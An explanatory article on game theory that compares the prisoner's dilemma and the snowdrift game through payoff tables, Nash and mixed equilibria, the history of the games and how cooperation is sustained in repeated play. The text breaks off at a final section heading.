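# The snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma: how payoffs change the equilibrium and the case for cooperation

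## Payoffs, best replies and the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game are simple mathematical models of cooperation in which two players each choose whether to do something costly and useful. Economists, political scientists and biologists use them to work out when self-interested people, animals or even microbes will help one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player does worst by working while the other idles, whereas in the snowdrift game, also called hawk-dove or chicken, a player does worst when nobody works. This difference looks small, but Doebeli and Hauert (2005) reviewed the research on both games in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner’s Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* and found that their lessons differ substantially.

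Both games belong to game theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines as the study of how agents' interacting choices produce outcomes, judged by those agents' own preferences. The outcome may be one that none of them intended. The prisoner's dilemma is the more famous of the two and the easier to solve.

### Two caps and four outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates the game with two people, Rose and Bill, who each own a cap in the colour the other wants. Each must either hand over their cap or keep it, without knowing what the other will do. If each values their own cap at 100 and the other's at 400, handing over a cap costs the giver 100 and brings the receiver 400. Game theorists write *c* for the cost and *b* for the benefit, where *b* > *c* > 0.

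In technical terms, a player who hands over the cap *cooperates*, and one who keeps it *defects*. Anatol Rapoport, an early student of the game, explained cooperation in *Prisoner's Dilemma* as choosing to promote a common interest. A defector is a player who does not make that choice.

Each player's payoff is their gain or loss from the starting position. If both hand over their caps, each gives up 100 and receives 400, for a gain of 300. If Rose hands hers over and Bill keeps his, Rose loses 100 and Bill gains 400. If both keep their caps, each gets 0. The payoff table below has one player's choice down the side and the other's along the top, and each entry is the payoff to the player at the side. The game is symmetric, so the same table applies to both players.

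| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | R = b − c = 300 | S = −c = −100 |
| **Defect** | T = b = 400 | P = 0 |

By convention, R is the *reward* for mutual cooperation and P the *punishment* for mutual defection. T is the *temptation*, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the *sucker's payoff*, the payoff for cooperating with a defector. In *Human cooperation in social dilemmas*, Kümmerli, Colliard and colleagues (2007) gave students in Lausanne a table with these four numbers and paid them in Monopoly money.

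The game is a prisoner's dilemma because its payoffs are ordered T > R > P > S, here 400 > 300 > 0 > −100. Rapoport's own example uses 10, 1, −1 and −10 in the same order, so players face the same temptation. The version that builds all four payoffs from *b* and *c* is called the donation game. As *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) notes, it satisfies the ordering whenever *b* > *c* > 0.

### Why both players keep their caps

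Rose does not know whether Bill will hand over his cap. If he does, she gets 300 by cooperating and 400 by defecting. If he keeps it, she gets −100 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A *best reply* is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other does, and defecting is Rose's best reply in both cases. It is therefore a *dominant choice*, one that gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does.

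The margin is *c*, or 100, in both cases because Rose's choice determines only whether she bears the cost of giving her cap. It doesn't affect whether she receives Bill's.

This argument asks very little of Rose. She has to know her own payoffs, and that is all. She needs no theory of Bill's character, and she need not even assume that Bill is rational, a point that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes about dominance in general. Most games are harder, because the best reply changes with the other player's choice and each player has to guess. For those, game theorists use a weaker idea. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. To find one in a small table, go through the cells and see whether anyone wants to move:

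- Both cooperate: either player can go from 300 to 400 by defecting, so this is no equilibrium.
- One cooperates and the other defects: the cooperator can go from −100 to 0 by defecting too, so this is no equilibrium either.
- Both defect: a player who switches to cooperation goes from 0 to −100, so neither switches.

Mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and it leaves each player with 0 when both could have had 300. Neither can fix this alone.

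Players at an equilibrium have no reason to change their strategies, but they do not always reach one. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no adjustment process meeting a few minimal conditions leads to equilibrium in every game. This matters little for the single-round prisoner's dilemma, where players who keep shifting towards the choice with the higher payoff will end up defecting, wherever they start.

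Some games have an equilibrium only if players can choose at random. The usual example is matching pennies, which *Nash equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions explained by Q-learning with intrinsic costs* covers alongside the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each show heads or tails; one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would have won by showing the other face. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads with probability one half, since a player facing even odds does equally well with either face and has no reason to change. In a *mixed equilibrium* like this one, each player chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent.

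Rose and Bill would not mix in the same way, because no probability that Bill could choose would leave Rose indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If Bill hands over his cap with probability *p*, Rose can expect 400*p* − 100 if she cooperates and 400*p* if she defects, so defecting gives her 100 more for every value of *p*. Random choice can be part of an equilibrium only where the advantage of defecting changes with the chance that the other player cooperates.

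### Two attempts to escape

Many people find this conclusion hard to accept, and some have argued that it must be wrong. Their argument is that Rose and Bill face the same table, so if both reason well, they will reason alike and make the same choice. The only possible outcomes would then be 300 each or 0 each, which would make it rational to cooperate. The economist Ken Binmore discusses arguments of this kind in *Immanuel Kant and my mother*. They share Kant's principle that one should act only as one could want everybody to act. Binmore thinks that the attempts to refute the standard analysis are fallacies and that the analysis itself is trivial.

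The step from "they will choose alike" to "so Rose should cooperate" is weak. If good reasoning leads Bill to hand over his cap, Rose still gets 400 by keeping hers. The argument would work if her decision fixed Bill's, but her decision does not fix his when they decide separately. In the standard analysis of both games, the choices are independent.

Kindness is the other way out of the dilemma. If Rose likes Bill and is glad when he gets his cap, the numbers in the table are wrong, because payoffs are meant to include everything a player cares about. Suppose each unit of Bill's gain is worth a fraction *w* of a unit to Rose. Handing over her cap now changes her payoff by 400*w* − 100. When *w* exceeds a quarter, or *c*/*b*, this change is positive and Rose is no longer in a prisoner's dilemma.

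Unselfish people can face a prisoner's dilemma too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group whose members rationally pursue any goals may do worse by those goals than if they had not pursued them rationally. Two charities competing for the same donors can overspend on advertising just as two soap manufacturers can. The dilemma depends on each player ranking the four outcomes in the order T, R, P, S.

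### What a single cooperator is worth

The two players' combined payoff is 600 when both cooperate, half that (300) when only one does, and 0 when neither does. Each gift takes 100 from the giver and brings the partner 400, so it adds *b* − *c* = 300 to the combined payoff whatever the partner does.

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses the same proportion for whole populations. In the donation game, a population's average payoff, scaled from 0 for the lowest possible payoff to 1 for the highest, equals the rate at which its members cooperate.

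When only one player cooperates, the pair is 300 better off in total than if neither had, but the gain is divided very unequally. The defector gains 400, while the cooperator, whose action produced the gain, loses 100.

A cooperator and a defector together earn exactly half as much as two cooperators because the 
payoffs are built from *b* and *c*. The ordering T > R > P > S does not guarantee this. If the temptation rises from 400 to 800 and the other payoffs stay the same, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a cooperator and a defector now earn 700 together, more than the 600 earned by two cooperators. Two players who met repeatedly would then do better by taking turns exploiting each other. Many writers exclude such cases by requiring that 2R be greater than T + S. The donation game always meets this condition, since 2R is 2(*b* − *c*) and T + S is *b* − *c*.

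Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, define a social dilemma as a situation in which individually rational behaviour leaves each actor worse off than mutual cooperation would have. The prisoner's dilemma qualifies because both players defect and get 0 each, when mutual cooperation would have given them 300 each. Defection does not have to be dominant, and a game with some cooperation at equilibrium is still a social dilemma if the players end up with less than full cooperation would have given them. Nowak calls the prisoner's dilemma the most stringent of the social dilemmas he compares, and the snowdrift game is among the milder ones.

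### From RAND to evolutionary biology

The prisoner's dilemma began as an attempt to challenge the Nash equilibrium. In January 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American military research organisation, had two people play the game a hundred times in a row. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, reprints the payoffs. Mutual cooperation paid one player half a penny per round and the other a penny. If both had defected in every round, as the equilibrium requires, they would have earned nothing and 50 cents, while full cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 cents and 65 cents.

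The encyclopedia article *Prisoner's Dilemma (Psychology)* reports that the two players cooperated 68 and 78 times and both defected in only 14 rounds. Those counts imply that both cooperated in 60 rounds, and with Roth's payoffs they reproduce the earnings to the penny.

Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against the idea that people play Nash equilibria. They asked Nash for comments, and he disagreed. He wrote that a hundred rounds between the same two people are one long game, in which each can respond to what the other has done, so the results are weak evidence of how people would play a single round. He was right, and one pair of players is also too few to show much. His remark also hinted that repetition might make cooperation rational, and much of the later research grew from that possibility.

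A few months later, the mathematician Albert Tucker, Nash's adviser at Princeton, wanted to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford and made up a story about two suspects in separate cells. Hauert (2005) gives a version with numbers in *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A suspect who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves 20 years. Each serves 10 years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. Cooperation here means staying silent, because the suspects are cooperating with each other, not with the police. Confessing is dominant because it reduces a suspect's sentence from one year to none if the other stays silent, and from 20 years to 10 if the other confesses.

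Many accounts credit Tucker with the name as well. Rasmusen (2005), who republished Tucker's handout of May 1950, gives its title as "A Two-Person Dilemma". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the earliest known use of "prisoner's dilemma" in print is in a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod did most to turn the prisoner's dilemma into the standard model of cooperation. Axelrod (1992) recalls in *Citation Classic Commentary* that he came to it out of concern about nuclear war. He invited experts to submit computer programs that would play the repeated game against each other, and the simplest entry, tit for tat, won. He suspected that the result also mattered for biology, so he brought in the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton, and the two published "The evolution of cooperation" in *Science* in 1981.

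In biology, the payoffs can represent effects on the number of offspring, so the organisms don't have to reason. In a well-mixed population that plays single rounds, defectors leave more descendants than cooperators for the same reason that Rose does better by keeping her cap, and cooperation dies out. Biologists therefore have to explain why animals help non-relatives, and repeated meetings are one possible explanation. Axelrod thought that the work spread because it was easy to understand, applied to many fields and gave people the hard-headed case for cooperating that they wanted. By 2025, a Google Scholar search for the game's name returned 62,000 results.

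All of that research starts from a model in which cooperators get nothing from their own cooperation. When Rose gives Bill a cap, only Bill benefits. *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence* gives food sharing as a real example of this. In the article's other example, cooperative hunting, the hunter eats too. Kümmerli and colleagues object that such cases are frequent but the prisoner's dilemma leaves them out. Someone who digs out a blocked road, for instance, can drive home on it, and so can a neighbour who didn't help. If the worker also benefits, refusing may no longer be the best reply to a player who refuses.

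## Two drivers and a snowdrift: why one shoveller is an equilibrium

The economist Robert Sugden described a game of this kind in 1986, in a study of how social norms emerge. Two drivers are heading home from opposite directions in a blizzard when a snowdrift blocks the road between them. Each can get out and shovel, or stay in the warm car and hope the other does it. Once the road is clear, both get home, whoever cleared it. In the version in *Cooperation in structured populations* (Hauert, 2004), the drivers cannot communicate, so each must decide without knowing the other's choice.

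### The drivers' payoffs

Shovelling is cooperation and staying in the car is defection. Getting home is worth *b* to each driver. Clearing the drift takes *c* worth of work, which the drivers split equally if both shovel. Kümmerli and colleagues set *b* at 300 and *c* at 200 for their snowdrift game. If both drivers shovel, each does 100 worth of work and ends up with 200. If only one shovels, that driver ends up with 100 and the other gets the full 300. If neither shovels, neither gets home and both get 0.

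| | The other shovels | The other stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | R = b − c/2 = 200 | S = b − c = 100 |
| **Stay in the car** | T = b = 300 | P = 0 |

The order is now T > R > S > P, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is T > R > P > S. The new values of *b* and *c* did not cause this change. With Rose and Bill's values of 400 and 100, the drivers' payoffs would be T = 400, R = 350, S = 300 and P = 0, which is still the snowdrift order. Likewise, if Rose and Bill valued their caps so that *b* was 300 and *c* was 200, they would still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

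Doebeli and Hauert turn the prisoner's dilemma into the snowdrift game by assuming that cooperation benefits the cooperator as well as the partner, and that two cooperators share the work. Only the first change can explain why S now ranks above P. A lone shoveller has nobody to share the work with, so the second change doesn't affect S and only makes mutual cooperation more attractive.

### Two equilibria with one shoveller

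If the other driver stays in the car, a driver gets 100 by shovelling and 0 by staying put. If the other driver shovels, a driver gets 200 by joining in and 300 by staying put. The best reply is to do the opposite of what the other driver does, so neither choice is dominant and a driver, unlike Rose, has to guess what the other will do.

The same check as before, cell by cell, finds the equilibria:

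- Both shovel: either driver can go from 200 to 300 by getting back into the car, so this is no equilibrium.
- Neither shovels: either driver can go from 0 to 100 by getting out, so this is no equilibrium either.
- One shovels and the other stays: the shoveller who stops falls from 100 to 0, and the idler who joins in falls from 300 to 200. Each would lose 100 by changing, so neither does.

Either driver could be the one who shovels, so the table contains two such equilibria. In each, the shoveller gets a third of what the idler gets, but stopping work would leave both drivers worse off. Scientific American's *Who should shovel the snow?* describes the arrangement as unfair to the shoveller but notes that it still gets them to their destination.

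Situations like this are common. Kümmerli and colleagues give the example of two scientists writing a joint paper. Each would like the other to do more of the work, but a scientist whose co-author does nothing is probably still better off writing the paper alone than having no paper. Kun, Boza and Scheuring (2006), in *Asynchronous snowdrift game with synergistic effect as a model of cooperation*, mention animal examples such as cooperative hunting, defending a territory, watching for predators and caring for young. Biologists used to look for elaborate explanations of such behaviour. Beraldo and Sugden (2014) observe in *The emergence of reciprocally beneficial cooperation* that many now suspect the animal often gains enough from its own effort to make it worthwhile, and that any help to others is incidental. Biologists increasingly use the snowdrift game to model such cases.

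The two games also differ in what a player could hope to get by bargaining. Suppose the players can talk beforehand and somebody will enforce whatever they agree. Sugden (2005) argues in *Free Riders* that this makes the single-round prisoner's dilemma trivial. Both players want an agreement to cooperate, and neither can sensibly hold out for a free ride, because the only threat available is to refuse to cooperate, and a player who expects a refusal will defect too.

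In the snowdrift game, a driver can realistically hope for a free ride. If the northbound driver announces that she is staying in her car and the southbound driver believes her, his best reply is to dig. She then gets 300, more than the 200 she would get from sharing the work, so she has a reason to reject an equal split even when she could have one. He can make the same announcement, and if both mean it, neither digs and both stay stuck. Enforcement alone doesn't settle this, because the drivers disagree about which agreement to enforce.

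Kun and colleagues studied what happens when one player acts first and the other responds. With the drivers' payoffs, the driver who moves first should stay in the car, because the other will then dig, whereas a driver who starts digging first will end up digging alone. In their model, which assigned the two roles at random, mutual cooperation emerged only when joint effort achieved more than the sum of the separate efforts and the population had some structure, such as groups or limited movement; otherwise one player did all the work.

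### When both drivers leave it to chance

In a third equilibrium, both drivers choose at random whether to shovel. It exists because the advantage of staying in the car now depends on what the other driver is likely to do.

Suppose the other driver will shovel with probability *p*. A driver who shovels expects 200*p* + 100(1 − *p*), or 100 + 100*p*. A driver who stays in the car expects 300*p*. These payoffs are equal, at 150, when *p* is one half. If each driver shovels with probability one half, neither can do better by changing, so this is the mixed equilibrium.

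For any *b* and *c* with *b* > *c* > 0, setting the two expected payoffs equal gives:

(b − c/2)p + (b − c)(1 − p) = bp

p = (b − c) / (b − c/2) = 1 − c/(2b − c)

With the drivers' numbers, that is 1 − 200/400, or one half. A more general formula, which *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025) gives for the snowdrift game, uses the four payoffs directly:

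p = (P − S) / (R − S − T + P)

Here the formula gives −100 divided by −200, or 1/2. For Rose and Bill's table, the denominator is 300 + 100 − 400 + 0, which is zero, so the formula has no solution. This is consistent with the earlier finding that no odds could make Rose indifferent.

When both drivers mix, there is a one-quarter chance that both shovel, a one-half chance that only one does, and a one-quarter chance that neither does. Each driver gets 150 on average, well below the 200 each would get from sharing the work. A pair with one shoveller also averages 200 per driver, but the shoveller gets only 100 and would prefer that both mix.

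The mixed equilibrium is a rather fragile prediction about two particular people. If one driver shovels half the time, the other does equally well by shovelling or staying in the car, and so has no particular reason to shovel exactly half the time. If one becomes even slightly more likely to shovel, the other should always stay in the car. The same fraction is much more robust when biologists apply it to whole populations, as the share of cooperators. The mixed equilibrium does have the advantage of treating the drivers alike, since two strangers in identical positions who cannot communicate have no way to decide which of them should dig.

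The more confident a driver is that the other will help, the less reason that driver has to get out. If the chance of help is above one half, the best reply is to stay in the car. At least in a single round, a driver therefore does better with a reputation for laziness than with one for hard work.

Caution has the opposite effect. A driver who shovels gets at least 100, while one who stays in the car could get nothing. Two drivers who each chose the action with the better worst case would therefore both shovel and get 200 each. In the prisoner's dilemma, an equally cautious player would defect, because cooperating risks a loss of 100. Both drivers shovelling is not an equilibrium, however, since each would do better by staying in the car if the other was shovelling.

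### The second shovel adds nothing

Rose and Bill's two gifts were worth twice as much as one, but a second shoveller adds nothing to the drivers' combined payoff. That payoff is 0 if nobody digs, 300 + 100 = 400 if one driver digs, and 200 + 200 = 400 if both do.

In general, the first shoveller gets two people home at the cost of one cleared drift, which adds 2*b* − *c* to the total. A second shoveller gets nobody home who wasn't going home already. The total amount of work stays the same and each driver does half of it. In terms of the four payoffs:

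T + S = b + (b − c) = 2b − c

2R = 2(b − c/2) = 2b − c

So T + S = 2R for every *b* and *c*. An outcome with one shoveller is *efficient*, meaning here that no other outcome gives the pair a higher total, but it is very unequal. Sharing the work moves 100 from one driver to the other without changing the total.

The pair therefore loses something only when nobody digs. In the mixed equilibrium this happens a quarter of the time, and the pair loses 400 each time, for an average loss of 100. This is the whole gap between the 400 the drivers could have had together and the 300 they can expect. In general, the average loss is *c*²/(2*b* − *c*).

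Kindness is less likely to change a driver's choice here than it was to change Rose's in the prisoner's dilemma, where she only had to value Bill's gain at more than a quarter of her own. A driver needs no kindness to get out and shovel when the other driver won't. But a driver who joins a lone shoveller gives up 100 to save the shoveller 100, which is worthwhile only for someone who cares more about the other driver's payoff than their own.

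Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, simulated populations in which concern for others can evolve. In their snowdrift game, this concern rose to the threshold at which people cooperate unconditionally and stayed there. Individuals with less concern could lose out when they confronted each other, and those with more could be constantly exploited. But the simulation assumed that everyone knows how much everyone else cares, which two strangers on either side of a snowdrift would not know.

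### Raising the cost of the work

Now suppose that the drift is twice as large. Getting home is still worth 300, but clearing the road costs 400. The story and the formulas stay the same, and the table becomes:

| | The other shovels | The other stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| **Shovel** | R = 100 | S = −100 |
| **Stay in the car** | T = 300 | P = 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A driver does better to stay in the car if the other digs, as before, but also if the other stays, because digging alone takes more effort than getting home is worth. Defection is therefore dominant, so both drivers stay in the car and get 0, when each could have had 100 by sharing the work.

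Doebeli and Hauert point out that the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when *c* lies between *b* and 2*b*, because clearing the road is then worth doing together but not alone. If *c* is below *b*, one driver will clear the road if the other doesn't. If *c* is above 2*b*, which is 600 here, the work isn't worth doing even when shared, and the best outcome for the pair is to leave the snow where it is.

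For drivers in the mixed equilibrium, the change from one game to the other is gradual. With *b* held at 300:

| Cost of clearing the drift | Chance that each driver shovels | Chance that nobody does | Each driver's expected payoff | Payoff if both shovelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 4% | 240 | 250 |
| 200 | 50% | 25% | 150 | 200 |
| 250 | 29% | 51% | 86 | 175 |
| 290 | 6% | 88% | 19 | 155 |

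As the cost approaches 300, the chance that either driver gets out to shovel falls to zero, and so does each driver's expected payoff. Cooperation has therefore almost disappeared by the time the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

When it is settled which driver shovels, the pair's total payoff drops abruptly as the cost of shovelling passes 300. At a cost of 299, the shoveller still gains 1 by digging, and the pair earns 301 in total. At a cost of 301, the shoveller would lose 1 by digging and so stays in the car, and the pair earns nothing. Raising the cost by 2 therefore reduces the pair's total by 301. Just above 300, a little goodwill or a small payment from the idler would be enough to get the road cleared, but the amount needed grows as the cost rises.

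Even in the prisoner's dilemma with the larger drift, a second shoveller adds nothing to the pair's total. With *c* at 400, one shoveller would bring the pair 300 − 100 = 200, and two would bring them 100 + 100 = 200. Rose and Bill's second gift doubled their total, so the order of the payoffs doesn't determine how much a second cooperator adds.

### Whether it is still a social dilemma

Researchers disagree about whether to call the snowdrift game a social dilemma. Doebeli and Hauert do, defining a social dilemma as a game in which defectors can exploit cooperators and a population at equilibrium has a lower average payoff than a population of cooperators would. The drivers' game meets both conditions, since an idler can exploit a shoveller and the average payoff is 150 at the mixed equilibrium, compared with 200 under mutual cooperation.

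Every game with the order T > R > S > P passes this test. In the mixed equilibrium, shovelling and staying have the same average payoff. A shoveller sometimes gets R and sometimes gets the lower payoff S, so that average must be below R.

But the test applies only to the mixed equilibrium. When one driver shovels and the other doesn't, they average 200, the same as if they shared the work. This outcome also doesn't meet the definition of a social dilemma that Raub, Buskens and Corten use, in which self-interested behaviour leaves each actor worse off than mutual cooperation, because the idler gets 300 and is better off. By that definition, whether the drivers are in a social dilemma depends on which equilibrium they reach.

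Kümmerli and colleagues defend the label differently. They argue that a player whose partner cooperates has an incentive to defect, and that defecting reduces the group's payoff. Their own table doesn't support the second claim. When one of two shovellers gets back into the car, the payoffs change from 200 each to 300 and 100, so the pair's total stays at 400.

Salahshour and Couzin add a condition that would make the claim true. They count the snowdrift game as a social dilemma when 2R > T + S, an inequality that many writers also require of the prisoner's dilemma. Even then, they call it a softer dilemma than the prisoner's dilemma because some cooperation survives at equilibrium. Other recent papers, including *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) and *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026), impose the same condition. *Disentangling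 trust from cooperation* (2025) makes it part of the definition of the snowdrift game, requiring T + S to be less than 2 when R is set to 1 and P to 0.

The standard snowdrift table fails this condition because the two sides are equal. Hauert often rescales the payoffs so that R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + *r* and S = 1 − *r*, where *r* is *c*/(2*b* − *c*). T and S then add up to 2, or 2R, whatever the value of *c*. Read literally, the definition in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* excludes the game in Sugden's story. This looks like a side effect of writing "greater than" instead of "at least", and it does not change which outcomes are equilibria.

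The inequality separates some cases that the payoff order cannot. The standard table assumes that two people with shovels do the same total amount of work as one. They might do less, for example if one breaks up the ice while the other clears it, or more if they get in each other's way. In the table below, *b* is 300 and a lone shoveller's work costs 200, as before. Only the total cost when both dig changes.

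| Total cost when both dig | R, for each driver | Pair's total with two shovellers (2R) | Pair's total with one shoveller (T + S) | Each driver's expected payoff in the mixed equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 225 | 450 | 400 | 171 |
| 200 | 200 | 400 | 400 | 150 |
| 300 | 150 | 300 | 400 | 120 |

All three versions have the snowdrift order, and all three are social dilemmas by Doebeli and Hauert's test. The label "social dilemma" fits well when two people dig more efficiently than one, because a pair with a single shoveller loses 50 compared with sharing the work. It fits badly when they get in each other's way. Two shovellers then waste 100 worth of effort, and the pair does best if one of them stays in the car, so mutual cooperation is the wrong ideal for the test to use.

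Sugden's version lies exactly between these cases. It seems reasonable to call it a social dilemma when the drivers have no way to decide who digs, since they can expect to lose a quarter of what they could have had. Once they have decided, the only remaining complaint is that the arrangement is unfair to the shoveller.

### Chicken, hawk-dove and the size of the payoffs

The snowdrift game has other names in different fields. According to EvoLudo, Hauert's website of tutorials on evolutionary games, economists and political scientists often call it *chicken*, and behavioural ecologists prefer *hawk-dove*. The best-known game of chicken is in the film *Rebel Without a Cause*, where two young men race stolen cars towards a cliff. Both names, according to EvoLudo, hide the connection with cooperation. In the car race, for example, neither driver does anything useful for the other.

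Kümmerli and colleagues treat chicken and hawk-dove as games with the same payoff ranking as the snowdrift game but a different structure. For hawk-dove, the difference is mostly in presentation, and Hauert shows how to convert the standard hawk-dove payoffs into snowdrift payoffs. In general, though, two games can have the same payoff ranking and still differ in ways that matter to the players.

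*Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, illustrates this with two games of chicken. In the lobbying game, T, R, S and P are 10, 8, 6 and 2, so one-sided cooperation gives the pair 16, as much as mutual cooperation does. In the other, two fishermen each decide whether to send out one boat or two. If both send one, each earns 4. If one sends two and the other sends one, they earn 6 and 1 respectively. If both send two, the catch per boat is so poor that each loses 1. Together the fishermen earn 7 at either one-sided equilibrium, 1 less than if both sent one boat.

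The size of the worst payoff matters even more. In the familiar version of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose each driver gets 1 for winning, 0 if both swerve, −1 for losing and −1,000 for a crash. These payoffs have the same ranking as in the snowdrift game, so the equilibria follow the same pattern: two in which only one driver swerves and one in which both choose at random. But in the random equilibrium, the general formula now gives each driver a 99.9 per cent chance of swerving. A crash would happen once in a million meetings, whereas the drivers at the snowdrift could expect their worst outcome a quarter of the time.

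## The same two drivers after every storm: the repeated game

Suppose the two drivers live along the same road and meet at a drift after every storm. Each remembers what the other did last time and can respond to it, so the winter is one long game in Nash's sense. Rose and Bill can also play repeatedly, with a new pair of caps each time.

### Twelve rounds in each game

The table below shows each player's total after twelve rounds with the Lausanne payoffs, for five ways of playing. *Sharing* means both players cooperate in every round. In *turn-taking*, one player works in odd rounds and the other in even rounds.

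| How the pair plays | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | 3,600 each | 2,400 each |
| Turn-taking | 1,800 each | 2,400 each |
| One player always does the work | −1,200 for the worker, 4,800 for the other | 1,200 for the worker, 3,600 for the other |
| Each tosses a coin every time | 1,800 each on average | 1,800 each on average |
| Neither ever cooperates | 0 each | 0 each |

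If Rose and Bill take turns, they make half as many gifts as they would by sharing, so they earn half as much. The drivers lose nothing by taking turns, because each storm leaves one drift and one shoveller can clear it. Together they earn 4,800 whether they share, take turns or leave all the work to one driver. The main objection to having a single shoveller was that it is unfair, and repetition removes that objection because the drivers can even out the work over the winter.

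In the drivers' mixed equilibrium, each tosses a coin to decide whether to dig. On average, nobody digs after three of every twelve storms, and each driver loses 600 over the twelve as a result. Rose and Bill have no mixed equilibrium, so for them coin-tossing is only a comparison.

### Retaliation against a partner who never works

The players also need a way to deal with a partner who stops cooperating. The best-known rule is *tit for tat*, the winner of Axelrod's tournament. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies what the other player did in the previous round. If the partner never works, the tit-for-tat player cooperates once and then refuses in every later round.

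Ramazi and Cao (2019), in *Global Convergence for Replicator Dynamics of Repeated Snowdrift Games*, give formulas for the totals when such rules meet over any number of rounds. A player who always cooperates with a constant defector earns S every time. A tit-for-tat player earns S once and P from then on. Over twelve rounds, with the Lausanne payoffs, the totals are:

| Player's rule against a partner who never works | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
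|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −1,200 | 1,200 |
| Tit for tat | −100 | 100 |
| Never cooperate | 0 | 0 |

Rose saves 100 a round by retaliating, but a driver who retaliates by refusing to dig loses 100 a round, because the road stays blocked for both drivers. The retaliation also hurts the idler, who gets 0 after each storm instead of 300.

This makes it hard for a driver to make a credible threat never to shovel again. If the idler believes the threat, the idler's best reply is to start digging. But if the idler stays in the car anyway, the driver who made the threat gets 0 after every storm by refusing to shovel and 100 by shoveling. An idler who understands these payoffs can wait for the other driver to give in. Rose has no such problem, because if Bill keeps his caps, she does better by keeping hers.

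Game theorists call a threat *credible* if carrying it out would be part of an equilibrium from that point on. The threat that neither driver will ever dig again is credible in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the snowdrift game, where one driver can credibly refuse to ever dig again only if the other is going to dig instead.

### How likely the next storm must be

Sharing is not an equilibrium of a single round in either game, so it can last only if a player who cheats now loses something later. The size of that loss depends on how long the players expect to keep meeting. The *continuation probability*, δ, is the chance after each round that the same two players meet again. A player can then expect δ/(1 − δ) more rounds, which is one if δ is 1/2 and nine if δ is 0.9.

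Suppose that a cheat gains *g* once and then loses *l* in every later round. Cheating doesn't pay if the gain is no larger than the expected loss:

g ≤ l × δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ g/(g + l)

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cheat saves the cost of one gift, so *g* = *c*. The credible penalty is that neither player ever cooperates again, so the cheat loses *b* − *c* in each later round. Sharing therefore requires δ ≥ *c*/*b*. With Rose and Bill's numbers, a cheat gains 100 now and loses 300 in each later round, so a one-in-four chance of meeting again is enough to sustain sharing.

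In the snowdrift game, a driver who stays in the car while the other digs saves half the work, so *g* is *c*/2, or 100. The drivers can't credibly threaten to refuse forever, but they can revert to one of the three equilibria of the single round.

One possibility is that after any cheating, both drivers choose at random as in the mixed equilibrium. Each then averages 150 instead of 200, so the cheat gains 100 and loses 50 a round, and sharing requires δ ≥ 2/3. In general, the loss per round is *c*²/(2(2*b* − *c*)), and the condition simplifies to:

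δ ≥ 1 − c/(2b)

The other possibility is that the cheat has to shovel alone from then on while the victim stays in the car. The cheat then gets 100 a round instead of 200. The one-time gain from cheating and the loss in each later round are both *c*/2, so sharing requires δ ≥ 1/2, whatever the values of *b* and *c*. No credible penalty can be harsher, because a driver who shovels after every storm gets at least 100 each time, whatever the other does. If the chance of another storm together is below one half, the drivers cannot sustain sharing.

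The cost of the work has opposite effects in the two games on the lowest continuation probability that sustains sharing. The table gives this probability for each game when *b* is 300.

| Cost of the work | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift, if cheating leads to random play | Snowdrift, if the cheat must shovel alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
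| 270 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

When the work costs less, sharing is easier to sustain in the prisoner's dilemma because a cheat saves less and has more to lose. In the snowdrift game, a lower cost also weakens the penalty of returning to random play. If the work costs 30, both drivers nearly always dig in the mixed equilibrium and average about 284, which is less than 1 a round below what they get by sharing. Cheating gains 15, so the penalty takes nineteen more storms to outweigh the gain. But failing to share matters very little in this case, because random play leaves the drivers almost as well off as sharing does.

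Making the cheat shovel alone is a harsher penalty, but the victim gets 300 a round while it lasts, more than from sharing, and so has no reason to forgive and some reason to make false accusations. With Rose and Bill, by contrast, after one of them cheats, both would be better off if they forgot about it, and a player who expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat.

Groups larger than two can sustain sharing in much the same way. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) covers a group in which one volunteer is enough and all volunteers split the cost. With two members, this is the snowdrift game. In a single round, every equilibrium without random choice has exactly one volunteer. If the group meets indefinitely, an equilibrium can have any number of volunteers from one upwards, provided that the members give enough weight to the future. The weight required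 does not simply rise or fall with the number of volunteers.

### Turn-taking without threats

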